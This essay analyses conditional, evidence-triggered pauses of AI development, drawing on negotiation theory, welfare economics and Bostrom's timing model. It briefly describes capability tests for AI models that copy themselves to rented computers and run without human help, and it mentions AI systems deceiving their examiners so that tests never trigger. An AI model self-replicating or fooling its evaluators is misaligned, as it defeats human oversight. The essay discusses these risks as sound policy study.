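# Pausing AI development only if danger signs appear: can it reconcile those who favor speed and those who favor caution?

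## What is an evidence-triggered pause, and whom is it meant to reconcile?

An evidence-triggered pause, or conditional pause, is a stop to AI development that begins only if a danger sign named in advance appears and ends only when the developer meets a stated condition. An unconditional pause starts now or on a fixed date, whatever the evidence shows. Supporters offer the conditional pause as a compromise between two camps. Those who favor speed want development to continue at or near full pace unless someone shows a strong reason to stop, while those who favor caution want it slowed or stopped unless someone shows a strong reason to continue.

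In 2023, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory proposed roughly the following rule during a written debate that Scott Alexander later summarized in *Pause For Thought* (2023). A company must test each new model for the ability to replicate on its own, which means copying itself to rented computers, finding money for the rent and continuing to run without human help. Testers break this ability into subtasks. If a model completes 80% of the subtasks with 80% reliability, the company stops making its models more capable and may resume only after showing that the feared harm will not follow.

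The arrangement has four parts. The default is that development continues. The trigger is the danger sign, with its threshold and test, in this case the 80% score. The response is what has to stop, which could be all work on stronger models or only their release to customers. The release condition is what the developer must show before work resumes. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated safety measure if a system shows a stated capability. It is the same device with a wider choice of responses.

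Some of the best-known appeals for a pause lack one or more of these parts. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published an open letter asking for an immediate six-month pause, which had neither a trigger nor a release condition. The institute's later call for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), signed by more than 50,000 people, has a release condition but no trigger. Its text, reprinted in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, would keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

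A conditional pause also needs certain abilities in place before anyone can rely on it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three: making new capabilities safe, judging how much risk a line of development carries, and holding development back when safety requires it. The trigger depends on the ability to judge risk, and the response depends on the ability to hold development back. The release condition depends on the ability to make new capabilities safe, so the pause will continue indefinitely if nobody learns how to do that.

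### From full speed to a permanent ban

The researcher's 2023 proposal compared five options, from least to most restrictive. The first is full speed, where companies scale up as fast as they can and test for safety only when testing doesn't slow them down. The second is iterative deployment, the way societies treat most new technology. They release it, watch for harm, fix what goes wrong, and keep a way to withdraw it. The third is the conditional pause. The fourth is a temporary unconditional pause, where the law bans models above some level of computing power, for instance anything stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. The ceiling would fall over time, since the resources needed to do great damage shrink every year. The fifth is a permanent ban, which would cover not just large models but also new designs, training methods and better chips.

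The researcher's ranking is less moderate than the proposal suggests. The researcher thought a well-enforced permanent ban, perhaps with a single closely watched government project, would be the best outcome, because a world able to agree on it could probably handle its other problems too. But the researcher considered such a ban unattainable. Among the remaining options, the researcher ranked the conditional pause first, iterative deployment and the temporary ban some way behind, and full speed last.

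Most of the reasons for preferring an evidence-triggered pause to a temporary ban concern timing. Safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came. The pause might well last longer, because evidence of danger would have strengthened the will to maintain it, though the researcher was very unsure of this. In the meantime, people would learn about misuse from real cases rather than guesses. No company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The proposal would also draw wider support, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and opposition fades as the condition becomes less restrictive and more clearly tied to harm.

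*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers might stop together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" were found. But the statement left open which capabilities were dangerous enough, so someone who would stop when an AI first succeeded in copying itself and someone who would stop only after a mass-casualty attack could both agree with it. A looser condition wins over more people who favor speed, but it makes the pause less useful to everyone else.

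The researcher conceded that a conditional pause is harder to explain, harder to write into law and easier to game, and that it might not start in time. To reduce that last risk, the researcher proposed setting the trigger low. Alexander gives two further objections, which apply to every kind of pause. The first is overhang, which means that computer hardware keeps improving during a pause, so AI may leap forward when the pause ends instead of advancing in small steps that people can study. The second is that less careful competitors catch up. The researcher thought both problems were real, but less serious than continuing with a model that looked very dangerous.

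Alexander sorts the positions in the debate a little differently. His Simple Pause is the six-month letter. His Surgical Pause, where he places the conditional proposal, starts just before AI turns dangerous and lasts a little less than the leader's head start, so a country two years ahead could stop for just under two years. Surgical and conditional pauses would begin at about the same point, but a surgical pause ends when rivals get close, even if no one has dealt with the danger, while a conditional pause ends when the developer has made its case. If making the case takes three years and the lead is two, supporters of the two plans would disagree about whether to resume development before the case is made.

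His Regulatory Pause, which he associates with David Manheim, lasts until governments have set up an agency that can inspect the most advanced models. It begins unconditionally and then becomes something like a standing conditional pause. His Total Stop is for people who expect AI systems to deceive their examiners or to be too dangerous even to test. A trigger is nearly useless to them, because a system that can fool the test will not set it off. He puts Nora Belrose under No Pause. She argued that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) was going well, and that a pause would push research toward less careful laboratories and countries.

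### What people value and what they expect

Whether a person favors speed or caution depends on both what they think matters and how likely they think catastrophe is. Treating the disagreement as purely moral, between people who prize progress and people who prize safety, confuses these two questions.

Two views from moral philosophy matter most to the first question. The person-affecting view is that a choice should be judged by how it affects people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child have wronged nobody, because there is no child to be worse off. Human extinction would be terrible because some eight billion people would die, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse. The longtermist view is that the interests of all possible future generations weigh heavily, so the loss from extinction would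 go far beyond the deaths of people now alive.

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the difference in 1984 by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. If only existing people count, the first war already causes nearly all of the loss. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much larger than the gap between peace and the first war, because only the second war would leave humanity with no future.

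Crossing the two questions gives four positions:

| | Thinks catastrophe unlikely | Thinks catastrophe likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Person-affecting view** | Speed: people who are ill now may live if AI brings cures in time | Caution: the people at risk are everyone now alive |
| **Longtermist view** | Speed: the future is safer if careful developers get there first, or before some other disaster strikes | Caution: decades of delay cost little beside the loss of every later generation |

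People make all four arguments, though they rarely state the moral view behind them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, offers material for the first in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who thinks the risk is small can use that story to argue against every month of delay, even though the essay calls for a slower pace. The argument for caution on behalf of the living appears in criticism from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before leaving the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", a charge that can be persuasive without any theory about unborn generations.

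A rough calculation shows that someone could support or oppose a delay, without any change in values, depending on their estimate of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to at most 60 million deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. So a person who cares only about people now alive should accept a year's delay if it reduces the risk by one point. If the whole risk is only a tenth of a point, the same person should refuse, because the delay would save at most 8 million people on average. This calculation doesn't include how many years of life each person stands to lose, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has analyzed the timing question for existing people in much more detail.

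Longtermists can favor speed as well as caution. People tend to associate them with caution because extinction would eliminate the whole future. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, supports that position by arguing that regulating AI too little is far worse than regulating it too much, and that a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. But longtermists also have to weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of going ahead. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI ends in death or steep decline within a century at more than 50%. He does not conclude that everyone should hurry, since a short, well-chosen pause could reduce the risk from AI without much effect on the other risk. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further and argues that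 never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

The 2023 debate is evidence against the pairing. Its participants were longtermists, forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous, yet they disagreed about whether a pause would help. Manheim concluded that the great majority of their differences were about predictions, not values. But the sample is narrow, since people who already share a moral outlook will naturally disagree mostly about other things.

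### Why a shorter pause is a different bargain

A conditional pause is also easy to confuse with splitting the difference. If one side wants no pause and the other wants ten years, splitting the difference gives five, which neither side has much reason to like. People who think the danger is small would have to accept five years of caution they consider useless, and people who think it is large would get a pause that ends on a set date whether or not the problem is solved. The six-month letter came close to such a compromise. Thousands signed it, including many who later took part in the debate, yet the organizers could not find one participant to argue for it. Alexander judged it so diluted that nobody really supported it.

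Shortening or weakening a pause may not reduce its benefits and harms proportionally. On the side favoring speed, wolajacy fears that even a brief halt would stall investment and bring on a long AI winter. On the side favoring caution, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses the analogy of a car in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour does not make the drive safe and the driver needs to stop. With a conditional pause, the two sides negotiate what would start and end it instead of how many years it lasts, so they can agree to it even if they expect it to last for quite different lengths of time.

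On September 12, 2026, after Amodei called for slower development, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said "pacing" does not mean stopping. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it does mean. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown but does not ask for one to begin. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. The popular proposal closest to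 a conditional pause would make a company halt development when outside auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. The trigger would be a failure to show safety rather than proof of danger. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this would come too late and that companies would talk their way past the auditors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, without waiting for further signs of danger.

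## Why might both sides accept a deal that each expects to win?

Two people who disagree about the future can still sign a contract whose terms depend on what happens, which negotiators call a contingent contract. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, from the Harvard Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who says his team can finish an extra room in two months and a customer who suspects that he is too ambitious or lying. The customer offers a 5% bonus for finishing on time and demands a 5% penalty for finishing late. The builder expects to earn the bonus and the customer expects to collect the penalty, so each thinks the clause improves the contract.

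The article draws on a book by Lawrence Susskind of MIT, who says such a contract lets people "live with" their differences instead of settling them. The contract also exposes bluffs, because a builder who knew he would be late would refuse the penalty. A conditional pause could likewise expose a bluff by a company that says its models are nowhere near dangerous. If the company believes this, it should be willing to promise to stop at a danger sign it doesn't expect to see.

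Both sides have more to gain from such a deal when their forecasts are further apart. In a negotiation exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, an athlete called Jessie gives a team, the Sharks, a 60% chance of winning the title, and the Sharks are much less hopeful. By each side's own forecast, a title bonus has an expected value of $6 million to Jessie and an expected cost of $1 million to the Sharks. These figures are consistent with a $10 million bonus and a team that puts its own chances at 10%. By contrast, a dollar the Sharks spend on salary is worth about 95 cents to Jessie.

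The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa argued that when people assume one side must lose whatever the other wins, both often end up worse off than if they had looked for joint gains. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that negotiators are most likely to find such gains when they search thoroughly for ways to build on their differences, and less likely when their concern for the relationship and their concern about being accountable are out of balance. That imbalance may be a problem here, because campaigners answer to supporters and AI companies answer to investors, and the two sides often have little relationship with each other to protect.

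### What each side gains

A conditional pause depends on an uncertain event, the appearance of a danger sign. The side that favors speed expects that no sign will appear and development will continue, while the side that favors caution expects that one will appear and everyone will then stop. Whether each side should take the deal depends on how it compares with going ahead without any pause and with pausing now.

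Going ahead and the deal differ only if the sign appears, since without it development continues either way. Let *p* be the probability that a party gives to the sign. Let *V* be the worth of pausing once the sign has appeared, meaning how much better the party thinks things will go if work stops at that point than if it continues. By taking the deal instead of going ahead, the party expects to gain

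*p* × *V*

Since the probability *p* is never negative, it affects how much the party gains but can't turn a gain into a loss. Whether the deal is an improvement depends on whether *V* is positive, meaning that the party would want to pause if it had seen the sign. That depends on its pause threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which it prefers more delay to going ahead. Someone who gives the sign one chance in a thousand of appearing and someone who thinks it almost certain to appear can therefore both accept the deal.

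The comparison with pausing now has two parts. If the sign never appears, the deal has spared the party a needless pause, which would have cost it *C*. If the sign does appear, both plans lead to a pause, but under the deal the pause starts later and harm may occur in the meantime. Let *R* be the risk run while waiting, counted as an expected loss. By taking the deal instead of pausing now, the party expects to gain

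(1 − *p*) × *C* − *R*

Both formulas assume that the sign is reliable. False alarms make *V* smaller, and missed dangers make *R* larger.

Suppose the side that favors speed thinks the danger sign has a 5% chance of appearing, while the side that favors caution thinks it has a 60% chance. Both value a pause after the sign at 10, but a needless pause would be a loss of 8 for the side that favors speed and only 2 for the side that favors caution. Each side measures these amounts in its own units, and the reasoning below doesn't require comparing them.

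| | Speed-favoring side | Caution-favoring side |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over going ahead | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.60 × 10 = 6 |
| Gain over pausing now, before subtracting the risk of waiting | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 | 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 |

Both sides do better with the deal than with either alternative, as long as waiting loses little. Each gets most of its benefit from avoiding the other side's preferred plan. The side that favors speed gains 7.6 by avoiding an immediate pause, and the side that favors caution gains 6 by avoiding a race with no provision for pausing.

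Both sides gain very little from the deal compared with their own preferred plans. If running the tests lowers the speed-favoring side's expected payoff by more than 0.5, it would rather go ahead without them. If waiting lowers the caution-favoring side's expected payoff by more than 0.8, it would rather pause now. The second limit is low. If all the risk of waiting falls in the 60% of cases where the sign appears, a loss of 0.8 overall is about 1.3 per case, so this side would prefer an immediate pause even if it were only about 13% better than a pause at the sign. For someone who thinks the sign is 95% likely to appear, the limit falls to 0.1, because the gain from waiting is only 0.05 × 2.

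The assumption that both sides value the pause at 10 implies that the sign would alarm them equally. If it alarms only the side that favors caution, *V* falls to zero or below for the side that favors speed, which then has no reason to prefer the deal to going ahead.

### When the preferred plan is out of reach

A side that prefers its own plan may still take the deal, because refusing doesn't guarantee that plan. Suppose the caution-favoring side loses 2 by waiting, so that it values an immediate pause at 7.2 and the deal at 6, both measured against going ahead. If it refuses, it may get the immediate pause or nothing. Holding out makes sense only if the chance of getting the pause is above 6 ÷ 7.2, or about 83%. The anonymous researcher behind the 2023 proposal reasoned similarly, preferring a permanent ban but thinking it unattainable.

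Those who favor speed can make a similar calculation. Suppose a company would not want to stop even after the sign appeared, and values a pause at that point at −2. Compared with going ahead, the deal lowers its expected value by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1. An immediate pause would lower it by 7.7. If the company sees a one-in-ten chance that a government will otherwise impose that pause, refusing the deal lowers its expected value by 0.77, so it should sign. But it would be signing to avoid regulation, and if the sign appears it will have a motive to break its promise.

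### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

The main philosophical objection is that people who accept the same deal for contradictory reasons have not really agreed. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin developed this objection against the Pareto principle, a basic rule of welfare economics under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin thought the rule plausible only when people also share their reasons, and he called it spurious unanimity when they share only the preference.

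Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects a large influx of goods and people to end the old way of life, which it would welcome. Everyone else there loves the old way of life, expects little traffic, and wants the bridge for the small convenience. An international organization will pay for it once the inhabitants agree, but Mongin argues that the organization should not treat their unanimity as a reason to build. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a harsher example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

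In Mongin's argument, an observer judging whether the option is good for society needs reasons for preferring it. The fact that people prefer it is not a reason, since they may have overlooked something or may be expressing a mere taste, so the observer has to look at why they prefer it. If their reasons conflict, the observer can't adopt them all, and the unanimous vote doesn't show which to adopt. The bridge may still be a good idea, but somebody has to show this without counting votes.

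Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice, two people who assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

A conditional pause could easily be one of them. A company executive who doesn't want a pause may support the deal because he is sure the danger sign will never appear, which would leave him free to build. A campaigner who wants a pause may support it because she expects the sign within a year. They are in the same position as the two groups in Mongin's country, and their agreement is very little evidence that the policy is wise.

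### A bet or a better decision?

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), the economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a way to tell which agreements between people with different forecasts are suspect. They start with two trades that have the same mathematics. In the first, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas. Each has one apple and one banana, and they swap so that Alice has two apples and Bob has two bananas. In the second, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether a barrel of oil will cost more than $100 in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds, and Bill thinks it is one-third. Each expects to end up with $1.33 on average, although there are only two dollars between them.

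Alice can't be mistaken about which fruit she likes, so nobody has reason to talk her out of her apples. But Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and no single probability would lead both to expect a gain from the bet. The Pareto principle requires that everyone affected prefer the deal. Gilboa and colleagues therefore add that there must be at least one belief that, if everyone shared it, would still lead them all to prefer the deal.

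The condition lets people with different beliefs make a deal. Agnes, a computer scientist, has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90% chance of success. Barry, an investor, gives it 30% but will put up the $1 million for half the profit. At his odds he expects to make $800,000, and he would expect a gain at any chance of success above one in six. Agnes gains too, because she no longer risks her own money. The deal doesn't depend on their sharp disagreement about the company.

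The worked example of the conditional pause passes this test. The next table shows the results if both sides agree on the probability that the danger sign appears, first using the speed-favoring side's 5% and then the caution-favoring side's 60%. As before, the gains over pausing now are shown before subtracting the risk of waiting.

| Shared probability | Gain over going ahead (speed / caution) | Gain over pausing now (speed / caution) |
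|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 / 0.5 | 7.6 / 1.9 |
| 60% | 6 / 6 | 3.2 / 0.8 |

Every figure is positive, and would be at any shared probability between 0 and 100%. The oil bet only moves money between Ann and Bill, while the conditional pause changes what happens to AI. Development stops when both sides would want it to stop and continues when both would want it to continue. Going ahead and pausing now can't do this, because neither depends on whether the danger sign appears. This difference from the oil bet is the best reply to the charge that the deal is a disguised bet.

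The reply does not cover every clause that negotiators might add. Suppose the speed-favoring side promises a concession worth 3 if the sign appears, perhaps support for a stricter law, and the caution-favoring side promises one worth 1 if it doesn't, perhaps an end to its campaign. Suppose each concession hurts the giver as much as it helps the other side. By their own probability estimates, the speed-favoring side expects to gain 0.8 and the caution-favoring side 1.4. But the exchange favors the speed-favoring side only if the probability of the sign is below 25%, and the caution-favoring side only if it is above 25%, so this part of the deal is a pure bet. A regulator who examined only the whole package might not notice, because the pause is valuable enough for the package to pass.

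The test can also be too lenient. Gilboa and colleagues describe two investors, Abigail and Bart, who start with two units of income each. A joint project will pay Abigail three and Bart nothing in one state of the world, the reverse in a second, and four to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart is certain of the second, so both invest. The project passes because both would expect to gain if they thought the third state was likely, though neither thinks it is possible. Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that people who contradict each other may all be mistaken, even about what they agree on. But they accept that almost any deal would pass if one added a remote possibility in which everyone is blissfully happy.

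*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter rule, under which every party must prefer the deal on each party's beliefs. Abigail and Bart's deal fails this test because Bart loses everything at Abigail's odds. The conditional pause passes, as the table shows, if waiting does little harm. But it fails for the company that signs only as insurance against regulation. At the company's own estimate of 5%, its expected loss is 0.1 if it signs and 0.77 if it refuses. At the caution-favoring side's 60%, it would refuse, because its expected loss would be 1.2 if it signed and only 0.44 if it didn't. Mongin's objection succeeds in this case because the company's support depends on the other side being wrong about the sign.

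These tests all assume that people can assign a single probability to the sign appearing. Many can't, and Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for them. But someone who will say only that the chance is between 1% and 70% can still tell that *p* × *V* is positive across that range.

### Why haven't they persuaded each other?

If both sides are reasonable and have heard each other's arguments, it is strange that one still says 5% and the other 60%. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot go on disagreeing under certain conditions, which Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe in a summary quoted by the economics site Econlib (2015). Both people must revise their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, and they must be people who would believe the same thing if they had the same information. Each must also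 know the other's opinion, know that the other knows theirs, and so on. An opinion reflects everything its holder knows, so learning it can substitute for learning the evidence.

Mongin gives an example of how much an opinion can reveal. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, look at it in private and put it back. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball will assume that the other drew a black one, and will say odd. If both drew white, they will both say odd and agree on the wrong answer. But once each hears the other's answer, they can work out that both balls were white, and both switch to even.

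Two later results apply the same reasoning to deals. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed that if cautious traders start from an arrangement that no trade could improve for everyone, receiving private information will never by itself lead them to agree on a trade, because anyone offered one should wonder what the other trader knows. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, found that if two people begin with the same beliefs and each understands what kind of information the other could have, discussing whether to accept a bet reveals enough that they won't agree to it.

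Both results weaken the case for the oil bet much more than the case for the conditional pause. The no-trade theorem assumes a starting arrangement that no change could improve for everyone. Going ahead whatever the evidence shows does not meet that condition if both sides would want to stop when the danger sign appeared. The two sides also do not have to keep disagreeing for the deal to work. The table shows that both would still gain if they talked until they agreed on 5%, or on 60%.

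People also seem to break the theorem's assumptions all the time. Gilboa and colleagues cite the huge volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people's beliefs differ. The two sides in the AI debate may have started from different assumptions about how technology behaves, in which case knowing each other's opinions won't bring them to agree. Or they may not be listening very carefully, which would be a reason to distrust both sides' numbers.

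The theorems do give the caution-favoring side reason to ask why a developer would sign quickly, since the developer knows its own models better than its critics do. In the Program on Negotiation article, Guhan Subramanian of Harvard notes that a skeptical homeowner who agrees to a contingent contract may be misinformed and end up paying a bonus for nothing. A developer that signs quickly may have good evidence that the sign is unlikely. If that evidence persuades the caution-favoring side to lower its estimate from 60% to 20%, its gain over going ahead falls from 6 to 2 and its gain over pausing now rises from 0.8 to 1.6, so the deal is still worth having. But the developer may instead know that the test is easy to pass, in which case the calculation no longer holds, because the absence of a sign would not mean that a pause is needless.

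### Agreeing on the rule and leaving the reasons alone

Mongin thought spurious unanimity could arise even when everyone agrees about the odds. In another version of the bridge story, everyone knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first result and regret the second, sentimentalists feel the reverse, and both groups support the bridge because each thinks the good outweighs the bad. Supporters of a pause could divide in the same way, with some wanting time for safety research and regretting the delay to new medicines, and others hoping the delay will become permanent.

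The no-betting test doesn't rule this out, since it checks only for conflicting beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues would see it as closer to the fruit trade. But Alice and Bob each eat their own fruit, while everyone in the country lives with both effects of the bridge. A pause is like the bridge in this respect, so an outsider still has to decide whether its effects are good on balance.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers another reply in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). He observed that courts and legislatures could hardly function if people had to agree on fundamental principles first. Instead, people reach what he called incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on a result and a modest explanation for it but not on a deeper theory. Laws protecting endangered species work without their supporters agreeing on why species should be protected. Some think humans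 have duties to nature, some think ecosystems need the species, and others think an obscure plant may turn out to contain a medicine.

Sunstein describes a case closer to a negotiation over AI, the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment each deserved, and they lacked the evidence to set sentences by their deterrent effect. So they based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences and argued for particular departures from the average. People negotiating a pause could likewise set aside the question of how much future generations matter and argue about which test result should stop work.

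However, Sunstein notes that people can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it requires, as legislators do when they demand "a margin of safety" and leave an agency to work out what that means. The 93% of surveyed experts who would pause at "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" have this kind of agreement. For a conditional pause, both sides need to agree on the particular case, even if they still disagree about principle.

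Sunstein's argument answers the complaint that people with contradictory reasons have not agreed at all. They have agreed on what to do, and that can be enough for a rule to be legitimate and to last. Mongin would not entirely object, since he thought spurious unanimity was a problem for democracy but did not call democratic rule into question. But Sunstein's argument doesn't show that the rule is good. He says himself that people may agree on a rule that is neither just nor efficient, and he suggests that the Sentencing Commission may have carried old prejudices into its guidelines when it based them on past averages.

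His account also helps explain how a deal can be fair to the losing side. One advantage of these agreements, he writes, is that the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their deepest beliefs false. The rule of law also limits what officials can decide once a dispute has begun. If a company and campaigners accept a trigger before anyone knows the test result, the company has less reason to complain if it has to stop, as do the campaigners if the danger sign doesn't appear and building continues. Like the builder and the customer, they chose the terms while each still expected to win. The argument is much weaker if one party already had a good idea of the result.

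The fact that both sides expect to win is an even weaker argument for the deal to people who never signed it. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restricting bets strongest when an institution manages other people's money, because the clients of a pension fund did not choose its opinions about oil. An AI company and a campaign group would be staking far more than pensions, on behalf of people who mostly don't know about the negotiation. The argument that should matter to those people is that the deal leads to a better decision whatever the odds. That argument applies only if they too would want to stop if the danger sign appears and continue if it doesn't, and if waiting for the sign is not too dangerous.

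## Is the disagreement about values or about risk?

A person's moral views help set their pause threshold, the level of risk above which they would rather wait, and their forecasts determine whether they think the actual risk is above it. With a few assumptions, we can calculate one threshold for the person-affecting view and another for the longtermist view. The gap between them is the range of risk levels at which the two moral views disagree about whether to pause.

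In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works through the person-affecting view in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. Superintelligence might cure most of what now kills people. Bostrom thinks other writers' comparison of AI development to Russian roulette is a bad analogy, because someone who declines to play is safe.

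His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without it, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at an average of 1,400 more years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

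(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so someone who puts the risk lower could still favor a temporary pause. Suppose the risk today is 80% and each year of safety work cuts it by a tenth. By Bostrom's formulas, people would live an average of 40 more years if AI were never launched, 280 if it were launched now, and about 820 if it were launched after a wait of a little under 14 years. Bostrom told a critic that he did not mean to call a 97% risk acceptable.

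### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's timing model lets people choose the launch date. Before launch, the living die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which matches an average of 40 years left. The risk of catastrophe falls by the same fraction every year. If *S* is the share of people still alive after *t* years and *P* is the risk that remains by then, the average person can expect

40 × (1 − *S*) + *S* × (1 − *P*) × 1,400

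more years of life. The part before the plus sign is the time people live while waiting. The rest is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting reduces both *S* and *P*, and the best date is the one that makes the total largest. Here are some of the resulting delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
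|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who recoded the model pointed out the slip in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula bears the reader out.)

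In the model, the longest waits come when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves fast, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't improve at all, people die during the wait without the launch becoming any safer. The model can also favor launches that most people would find appalling. When the risk falls by 1% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 69%, because by then the deaths from another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety.

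Bostrom then varies people's preferences. In his basic model, a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year gives a wait of 8.1 months. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the wait grows to 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they should launch at once. If, on top of that, they value each extra year less the longer they have already lived, the wait is 1.1 years. In this case, such differences in taste among people who hold the person-affecting view shift the date by a couple of years at most.

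Bostrom says at the outset that he is leaving future generations out, deferring the longtermist calculation to later work that might never get done. He also says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Comparing the two moral views therefore requires a formula that covers both.

### A simple pause threshold

Let *P* be the probability of catastrophe if development goes ahead now. Let *r* be the fraction by which a year of waiting reduces *P*, and let *h* be the yearly hazard of waiting, meaning the share of what a person values that a year's delay can be expected to destroy. A year of waiting raises the chance of success by *rP*. It also loses a share *h* of the successes that would have happened anyway, which is *h* × (1 − *P*). More delay is therefore worth it while

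*rP* / (1 − *P*) > *h*

and the two sides are equal when *P* = *h* / (*h* + *r*), which is the pause threshold. Binder's 2021 model of the longtermist case, which Bostrom summarizes, has the same structure. There the best time to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

Suppose *r* is 10%. On the person-affecting view, the harm in waiting is that people die before superintelligence can help them. With Bostrom's death rate, *h* is 2.5%, so the threshold is 20%. On the longtermist view, those deaths are a small loss compared with the whole future, and the main danger in waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.5% a year, the threshold is about 5%.

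The 0.5% annual risk is only an assumption. It adds up to about 39% over a century, which is high but still below Alexander's figure of more than 50% for death or steep decline without AI. If the risk were 0.1% a year instead, the longtermist threshold would be about 1%.

The rule agrees well with Bostrom's more exact formula, which puts the person-affecting threshold at 18.6% instead of 20%. His full table has 49 combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The rule matches the table on whether to wait in 45 of them, gives a tie in one, where the risk is exactly 20%, and fails in three extreme cases. In two of these, the risk is 95% or more and there is almost no safety progress. Superintelligence is then so unlikely to help that the ordinary years people live while waiting, which the rule ignores, start to matter. In the third, the risk is 1% and almost disappears within a year, so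 waiting a few weeks is worthwhile even though waiting a whole year would not be.

The agreement shows that the rule is a fair summary of Bostrom's model, but the model is itself simplified. In both the rule and the model, superintelligence arrives on a single day, everyone knows the risk, and catastrophe means death. Several of Bostrom's readers objected that a bad outcome could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, both thresholds fall by half.

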